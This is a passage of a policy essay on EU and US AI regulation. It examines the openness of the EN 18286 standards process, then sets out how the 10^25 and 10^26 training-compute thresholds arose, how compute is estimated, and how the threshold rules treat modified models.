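The critics' strongest argument concerns openness. The EU's Court of Justice held in 2016 that harmonised standards form part of EU law, and in 2024 that the public therefore has a strong interest in free access to them. The Commission applies the 2024 ruling only to standards it has cited. Drafts, agendas and minutes stay confidential, partly because disclosure could harm the commercial interests of CEN and CENELEC, whose members sell standards. Citizens are therefore entitled to a free copy only once the text is hard to change. While the draft of EN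 18286 was still open for comment, DIN charged from €149.80 for it. Some national bodies let people read drafts online without buying them.

Corporate Europe Observatory wants rules like those for the Commission's expert groups, whose members must declare that they have no conflict of interest. The Commission answers that such rules would exclude engineers from AI companies, whose knowledge the committee needs. This is a good argument against banning people with an interest, but it does not justify keeping their interests secret. An engineer at Microsoft may know the best way to test robustness, but readers could judge the proposed test better if they knew that a Microsoft engineer had proposed it.

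Dividing the work differently would also help. Committees are well suited to deciding how to calculate an impact ratio and how many applicants a reliable test needs. Legislators or the Commission could then set the minimum acceptable ratio. Article 41 of the Act already allows the Commission to write "common specifications" itself if the standards are missing or inadequate. The Commission told the Ombudsman that it had no plans to use this power but would reconsider if a finished standard fell short.

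### The four tests applied to EN 18286

An auditor can measure compliance with EN 18286 reasonably well, because procedures leave records. But the auditor is measuring the company's conduct, and under the Commission's own checklist, a harmonised standard should set requirements for products, not for a company's competence or resources. EN 18286 could hardly do that, since Article 17 regulates the company. The first AI standard with legal effect therefore covers one of the duties furthest removed from the people the software affects.

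The standard is suited to preventing harms caused by neglect. If a hiring tool rejects disabled applicants because nobody ran the planned tests, a working quality system should catch the problem. But if the company ran the planned tests and had chosen the wrong ones, the system could record success every quarter while the tool kept rejecting those applicants. The unfinished standards on bias, data and accuracy are meant to prevent this.

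Compliance should be manageable for companies that already have an ISO management system. Small firms will find it harder, although Article 17 lets a provider adapt the system to its size. The bigger worry is timing, because EN 18286 took eleven and a half months from the start of its enquiry to its citation. At that speed, a standard that enters enquiry in January 2027 would be cited around the end of the year, just as the duties for hiring and credit software begin, leaving companies no time to adapt. Delays would most affect makers of some biometric systems, such as facial recognition, because the Act lets them assess their own products only if they apply harmonised standards or common specifications, and otherwise requires an outside assessor.

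CEN and CENELEC can revise the standard without a vote in Parliament, but the citation names the 2026 edition, so a new edition has no legal effect until the Commission has assessed and cited it. Texas, by contrast, protects companies that follow the latest version of NIST's profile, whatever NIST puts in it. The European method is slower, but it requires a public authority to examine each change. Frequent changes would also burden companies. Under the October 2025 shortcut, JTC 21 would start on a second edition as soon as it published the first, so a company could still be training its staff on one version while the committee corrected it.

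## The training-compute threshold, from proposal to statute

The standards committees are still working on figures for the AI Act's general duties, but legislators wrote one important figure into the Act themselves. The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ operations. American laws and bills on advanced models mostly use 10²⁶. Both figures entered official texts in the autumn of 2023, within six weeks of each other.

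### Counting the operations

As a rule of thumb, training takes six operations per parameter per token. To process a token, the chips do about one multiplication and one addition for each parameter. They then work backwards to calculate how to adjust each parameter, which takes about twice as many operations. Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B, which has 405 billion parameters, on about 15.6 trillion tokens, so its training took about 6 × 405 billion × 15.6 trillion, or 3.8 × 10²⁵, operations.

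The other method starts from the chips. Meta reported using about 30.8 million chip-hours on Nvidia H100s, each of which can do roughly 10¹⁵ operations a second at peak. Chips spend much of their time waiting for data, and Meta's ran at around 40 percent of peak speed. Multiplying 30.8 million hours by 3,600 seconds per hour, 10¹⁵ operations per second and 0.4 gives 4.4 × 10²⁵ operations.

The two results are close, which seems to be typical. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele et al., 2025), a study for the European Commission, compared both methods on 23 estimates and found that they differed by a factor of 1.4 on average. It recommends that developers report both figures, because a large gap suggests that something was left out. Outsiders' estimates are less precise because they rarely know how busy the chips were. The usual range is 20 to 60 percent of peak speed, which for Llama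 3.1 405B gives between 2.2 × 10²⁵ and 6.7 × 10²⁵ operations. That model is above the EU's threshold either way, but one that took a third of the chip time could fall on either side.

Deciding which operations count is harder. AlphaGo Zero, a Go program from DeepMind, learned by playing against itself. It used about 5.4 × 10¹³ operations to choose each move and about 10¹¹ to learn from it, so a developer who counted only the learning would miss more than 99 percent of the operations. Developers now train language models similarly, by having them attempt a problem many times and rewarding the good attempts.

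Erben and colleagues would count this kind of work because it depends on the model in training, but would leave out training data that another model wrote and that anyone could reuse. One of the AI Act's recitals, however, lists generating such data among the activities that count, so a developer who followed the study's advice might report too little. The total is also unclear when a developer combines models. One large model built from ten that each took 10²⁵ operations could reasonably be counted at 10²⁵ or 10²⁶. Erben and colleagues recommend the lower figure but acknowledge that a developer could use this rule to hide computation.

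The Commission's guidelines accept either method if the estimate is accurate to within about 30 percent. Regulators mostly have to take the developer's word for the figure. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) compared three jurisdictions and found that none had an independent technical way to check reported compute or detect unreported training runs. Erben and colleagues suggest that a regulator could look for models that perform suspiciously well for their declared compute, and could ask cloud companies how much computing they supplied. But they doubt that the AI Act gives the Commission clear authority to get that data.

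### Why compute, and why 10²⁶

The idea that training compute predicts a model's abilities came largely from AI companies' own research. In 2018 Dario Amodei and Danny Hernandez, then both at OpenAI, showed that the compute used in the largest training runs had doubled every three to four months since 2012. Two years later an OpenAI team published "scaling laws", smooth curves showing how a language model's errors in predicting text fall as its developer adds compute. Erben and colleagues show the same pattern in 231 models. But the pattern describes average prediction error, and compute predicts performance on any single task much less reliably. This matters for legislation because a legislator worried about biological weapons cares about a few particular tasks.

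Compute also had two practical advantages, and in 2023 no other measure had both. Unlike dangerous abilities, it can be measured without a finished model. And because compute is expensive, a threshold mostly affects companies that can afford lawyers and safety staff.

*Frontier AI Regulation*, a July 2023 paper by Markus Anderljung and 23 co-authors, several of whom worked for OpenAI or Google DeepMind, gave 10²⁶ as an example of where a threshold might go. OpenAI had not disclosed the compute used to train GPT-4, then the strongest public model, but outside estimates put it at about 2 × 10²⁵. A threshold of 10²⁶ was therefore about five times the largest known training run and would cover only the next generation of models.

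President Biden's executive order of 30 October 2023 used the same figure, requiring developers to tell the government about training runs above 10²⁶ operations and share their safety test results. The order set a much lower threshold, 10²³, for models trained mainly on biological sequences such as DNA, and it also covered owners of very large computing clusters. It did not explain any of these figures. In December 2023, Brendan Bordelon reported in Politico that RAND, a think tank with funding from Open Philanthropy, had helped shape the order, including its reporting requirements. RAND is therefore a plausible source for the 10²⁶ threshold, but the public record doesn't show who picked it.

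The threshold went through notice and comment once, after the Commerce Department proposed a rule in September 2024 that would have kept it at 10²⁶ and made the reporting regular. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, before the department had finished the rule. According to Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025), the first model estimated to have used more than 10²⁶ operations in training was xAI's Grok-3, released in February 2025.

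By then California's legislators had copied the figure into SB 1047. The bill's first version also covered any model that could reasonably be expected to perform as well as one trained with 10²⁶ operations in 2024. This clause would have tied the bill to a fixed level of ability as training became more efficient. But it would also have applied to more developers every year, including smaller ones, and nobody could have been sure in advance which models it covered. Legislators replaced it with a condition that the training compute cost more than $100 million.

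SB 53 kept the 10²⁶ threshold, dropped the cost requirement and counted any later training the developer adds to a model. New York's RAISE Act, as the legislature passed it, combined 10²⁶ with SB 1047's $100 million cost requirement and added a separate rule for distilled models. The FRONTIER Act also uses 10²⁶. The legislators who copied the number do not seem to have offered new evidence that serious danger begins at that level.

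### How the European figure fell to 10²⁵

On 28 November 2023, four weeks after Biden's order, Spain, which held the Council's presidency, sent the other national governments a compromise text for the last trilogue on the AI Act. The text, in the Council of the European Union's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023), set the threshold at 10²⁶. Spain did not explain the figure, though the American order is the obvious source. The text also presumed that a model had a significant impact on the EU market once 10,000 registered business users had access to it.

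Ten days later the negotiators agreed on 10²⁵. No public document seems to record who proposed the lower figure or what the others said about it. Shortly after the deal, the Commission partly explained the choice by saying that the threshold captured GPT-4 and probably Google's Gemini. At 10²⁶, the Act's strictest duties for models would not have applied to any model on the market. Parliament had the clearest motive to lower the figure, because its June text had put duties on every foundation model, but that doesn't prove it made the proposal. The test based on business users remained only as one of the criteria the Commission considers when it designates a model individually.

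The American drafters set their threshold just above the compute used to train the best model of 2023, and the Europeans set theirs just below it. Neither threshold was based on a measurement of danger. This was a reasonable way to start when nobody knew how much compute a dangerous model would need, but it ties both thresholds to the technology of a single year.

### How many models are above each threshold

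The best public count comes from Epoch AI, a non-profit research institute. It lists 33 models at or above 10²⁵, from 12 developers. OpenAI made eight of them, Google six and Anthropic five. Epoch found another 22 models that it thinks are probably below the threshold but can't rule out. Only Grok-3, at 4.6 × 10²⁶, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, at 1.5 × 10²⁶, have estimates above 10²⁶, and Epoch calls the Claude estimate speculative. Eight of the 33 have no numerical estimate.

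The list stops in the middle of 2025, so today's totals must be higher. Epoch AI has since estimated that xAI's Grok 4 took about 5 × 10²⁶ operations to train, the most of any model it knows of. It also estimates that training compute for the leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. In May 2025 Epoch projected that about 30 notable models would exceed 10²⁶ by the start of 2027, with 10 in its conservative scenario and 80 in its aggressive one. Its central projection for 2030 is more than 200.

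These figures depend on a lot of guesswork. When a developer publishes nothing, Epoch often estimates a model's compute from its test scores. Epoch checked this method on models whose compute it knew, and the estimates were wrong by a factor of 2.2 on average. One of these models, Alibaba's Qwen-2.5 72B, took 7.9 × 10²⁴ operations, but the estimate was 1.5 × 10²⁵, which wrongly put it above the EU's threshold. Epoch warns that the weakest estimates in its wider database could be wrong by a factor of 30. An official list would be much better, and the AI Act requires the Commission to publish one.

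The number of models matters because someone has to check them. The Commission's model evaluation unit had 36 staff when it gained enforcement powers, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). That is about one person for each model on Epoch's mid-2025 list. The Act eases the load a little by giving providers of models already on the market before August 2025 until August 2027 to comply.

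### What a compute threshold misses

Better methods let developers do more with the same compute. Researchers at Epoch estimated in 2024 that the compute language models need to reach a given level of performance was halving about every eight months. At that rate, three years of progress cuts the requirement by a factor of about 23, so a developer could match GPT-4 with roughly 9 × 10²³ operations, less than a tenth of the EU's threshold. DeepSeek's V3 was close to the best models of its time, and it trained with about a third of the compute that triggers the EU's presumption. It uses about 37 billion of its parameters for each token and trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, which gives about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations.

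Further training after the main run can change a model using relatively little compute. When the Allen Institute for AI tuned a 405-billion-parameter model to match people's preferences, the tuning took about 5 × 10²⁰ operations, compared with 4 × 10²⁵ for the original training, and the model's average score on a set of tests rose from 58.2 to 61.2. In another experiment that Erben and colleagues describe, a much smaller model's score on school maths problems rose from 45 to 68 percent after extra training that used about 2 percent of its original compute.

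Distillation weakens the threshold further. New York's rule for distilled models addresses this but exempts those that cost $5 million or less. Without a minimum cost, the law could have covered a student who distils a small model for a course project.

Developers can also add compute after training. A model that works on a hard problem for an hour, or tries it a hundred times and submits the best answer, can do things it can't do in a few seconds. *Beyond Training* (2026) reviewed the existing laws and thresholds and found that none imposes a duty based on the compute used when people run a model. Such a duty would be hard to write because a developer can control how long its own product thinks, but not how long other people run downloaded copies.

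Partly for these reasons, a newer and better model doesn't always use more training compute. OpenAI's GPT-5, released in August 2025, probably used less than GPT-4.5, which came out six months earlier.

Sara Hooker, one of Anderljung's co-authors in 2023, published a long critique of compute thresholds in 2024, while running the research lab of the AI company Cohere. She argued that the link between compute and risk was too uncertain and changing too fast to support a fixed number. Cohere's models are smaller than the largest ones, so it had less to fear from a high threshold than OpenAI did, and her argument does not look self-serving. She wanted to improve thresholds more than to abolish them, for example by adjusting them as the field changes and combining compute with other measures of risk.

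Defenders of compute thresholds mostly concede these limits and reply that a threshold only has to identify the models that deserve a closer look. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) argues that 10²⁶ imposes little burden, because only a few companies can afford such training runs and each does only one or two a year. That was true when the paper came out, but by Epoch's projections it won't be for long. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) argues more generally that any threshold is a compromise between what a regulator cares about and what someone can measure. Even *Beyond Training*, which proposes rules on the use of models, would keep training compute as a first screen.

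The defence works better for the EU than for the American states. Under the AI Act, the Commission can designate a model below 10²⁵ individually, with or without an alert from the Scientific Panel, so it can correct for a mistake in the number. A developer above the threshold can also argue that its model is not among the most advanced. SB 53 has neither provision, so its threshold has to be much more accurate than one that only tells officials where to start looking. A model trained with 9 × 10²⁵ operations falls outside the law, even if it turns out to be excellent at designing viruses.

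### When a modified model counts as a new one

Many companies build on someone else's model, so the Commission needed a rule for when a company that modifies a model takes on a provider's duties. Its draft in the spring of 2025 set fixed amounts of computation. A company modifying one of the most capable models would have become a provider if the modification used more than a third of 10²⁵ operations. Pinsent Masons, a law firm, reported that the AI Office knew of no existing modification that large.

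The final version, in the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025), instead sets the limit relative to the original model. A company that modifies a model normally becomes a provider if it uses more than a third of the compute used to train the original. For Llama 3.1 405B, the limit would be about 1.3 × 10²⁵ operations, or nearly nine million hours on an H100. That would cost about $18 million at $2 an hour, so very few companies will reach it by accident. A company that does reach it has to document only its own changes and the new training data, according to the Commission's *General FAQ*, though further duties apply if the model poses systemic risk.

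The rule is simple and protects small companies, but it has two weaknesses. The first is that further training can transform a model with a small share of its original compute. DeepSeek trained its reasoning model R1 on top of V3, and this further training took about 20 percent of R1's total compute, or a quarter of the compute used for V3. Another company doing the same work would have stayed below the one-third threshold and would not have become a provider, although R1 was far better at reasoning than V3.

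The other weakness comes from the change between draft and final text. If the original model took 10²⁶ operations, a company can add 3 × 10²⁵ and still be under a third of the original's compute. That is three times what the Act treats as a sign of systemic risk in a new model. Under the draft, the limit would have been about 3.3 × 10²⁴ whatever the size of the original. The Commission kept that limit only as a fallback, described by Slaughter and May, another law firm, for when a company can't know or estimate the original's compute. So a company that knows its starting model used a very large amount of compute gets a looser limit than one that can't estimate the amount. The Commission could fix this by applying whichever limit is lower.

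Under SB 1047, anyone who fine-tuned a covered model with at least 3 × 10²⁵ operations, at a cost of more than $10 million, would have become responsible for the result. The compute threshold was close to a third of 10²⁶, but it wouldn't have grown with the size of the original model.

The same guidelines set the threshold for a model to count as general-purpose at all. According to Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025), the Commission's working paper suggested 10²² operations, and the final guidelines raised this to 10²³. The Commission consulted the public for a month in between, so the change may well have come from comments. But it also took advice from national governments and its own pool of experts, and the final figure doesn't show whose argument succeeded.

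### Should the EU raise 10²⁵?

Erben and colleagues advised the Commission to raise the systemic-risk threshold from 10²⁵ to 10²⁶ because the current one covers older models that probably pose no systemic risk. They suggested aiming to cover the 10 to 20 most advanced models and reviewing the threshold twice a year. They forecast that between 25 and 2,007 models would exceed 10²⁵, depending on the date and the assumptions, which is too wide a range for planning a regulator's staffing. Jaime Sevilla, a co-author, runs Epoch AI, and the study relies heavily on Epoch's data, so its agreement with Epoch's own reports is weaker evidence than agreement between independent sources would be.

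The study also explains why it isn't obvious whether to raise or lower the threshold. More efficient training is a reason to lower it. A small staff is a reason to raise it, and so is society's growing experience with models of a given ability, for instance when companies use AI to fix the security holes that AI can find. How to weigh these reasons depends on what the threshold is for.

The AI Act fairly clearly implies that the Commission should raise its compute threshold, because the Act defines the systemic-risk category by comparison with the most advanced models, and a model trained with 2 × 10²⁵ operations is no longer one of them. The American laws address catastrophic harm, and a model that can help someone build a weapon does not become safer when a better model appears. On that reasoning, legislators in the United States may eventually have to lower their thresholds, which the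 FRONTIER Act would not let officials do.

Raising the European figure tenfold may also be too much. Erben and colleagues mention a threshold that would stay at a tenth of the largest known training run. With Grok 4 at 5 × 10²⁶, this would currently be 5 × 10²⁵. Of the 25 models on Epoch's list with a compute estimate, four exceed that level and two exceed 10²⁶. A threshold that moved automatically would spare the Commission the decision, but it would make planning hard for developers, and a company could influence everyone's duties by what it disclosed about its own largest run.

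National governments have asked for a higher figure too. France and Germany wanted one to ease the burden on local companies, according to *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold* (Bertuzzi, 2025). The French company Mistral is the clearest example. Epoch puts its Mistral Large at 1.1 × 10²⁵ and Mistral Large 2 at 2.1 × 10²⁵, so a threshold of 10²⁶ would free both from the stricter duties. There is little public evidence of companies asking for a particular number, but they have little need to if two large governments are asking on their behalf. Yoshua Bengio, who helped write the Code of Practice, also supported a revision, which suggests that the case for one does not rest only on the companies' interests.

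The Commission has been slow to update the threshold. It planned to brief national governments on an update in September 2025 and did not want to tie the question to its wider package of amendments. According to LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026), an internal note from early 2026 listed a review of the threshold among the year's priorities but said work on the other criteria for systemic risk could wait. In April, Bertuzzi's *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (2026) reported that the Commission still hadn't committed to a change and that tens of models would probably pass the threshold in the following months. The threshold was still 10²⁵ in September 2026, a month after enforcement began.

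The delay is odd because the AI Act makes the threshold easier to change than almost anything else in it. The Commission must adjust it when necessary to keep up with the technology, and can do so without proposing a new law. Spain's text of November 2023 would have used implementing acts, on which national governments vote in a committee. The final Act uses delegated acts, which the Commission adopts and which take effect unless Parliament or the Council objects, normally within three months.

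| Law or bill | Threshold | Who can change the number | Limits on the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| US executive order (2023, revoked 2025) | 10²⁶, or 10²³ for models trained mainly on biological sequences | Commerce Department | None on direction |
| EU AI Act (2024) | 10²⁵ | Commission, by delegated act | Parliament or the Council can block it |
| SB 1047 (2024, vetoed) | 10²⁶ and a cost above $100 million | A state agency, from 2027 | The cost requirement would have stayed |
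| SB 53 (California, 2025) | 10²⁶ | Legislature, after yearly advice from the Department of Technology | Needs a new law |
| RAISE Act (New York, 2025) | 10²⁶ | Legislature | Needs a new law |
| FRONTIER Act (bill, 2026) | 10²⁶ | Under Secretary of Commerce | Upwards only |

SB 1047's $100 million cost requirement would have raised the effective compute threshold without anybody deciding to, because an operation gets cheaper every year as chips improve. At $2 an hour for an H100, a run of 10²⁶ operations costs about $140 million. If the price had halved, the same run would have cost $70 million and the bill would no longer have covered it. A developer would have had to use about 1.4 × 10²⁶ operations to reach $100 million, and more after each further fall in price. The state agency could not have brought the cheaper models back in by lowering the compute figure.

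The European procedure lets the Commission raise or lower the threshold, but a company planning a large training run now can't tell whether the stricter duties will apply when the model is ready. Erben and colleagues propose that regulators publish a non-binding range for future thresholds, based on how fast compute is growing. The Commission could publish such a range before it settles on a new number.
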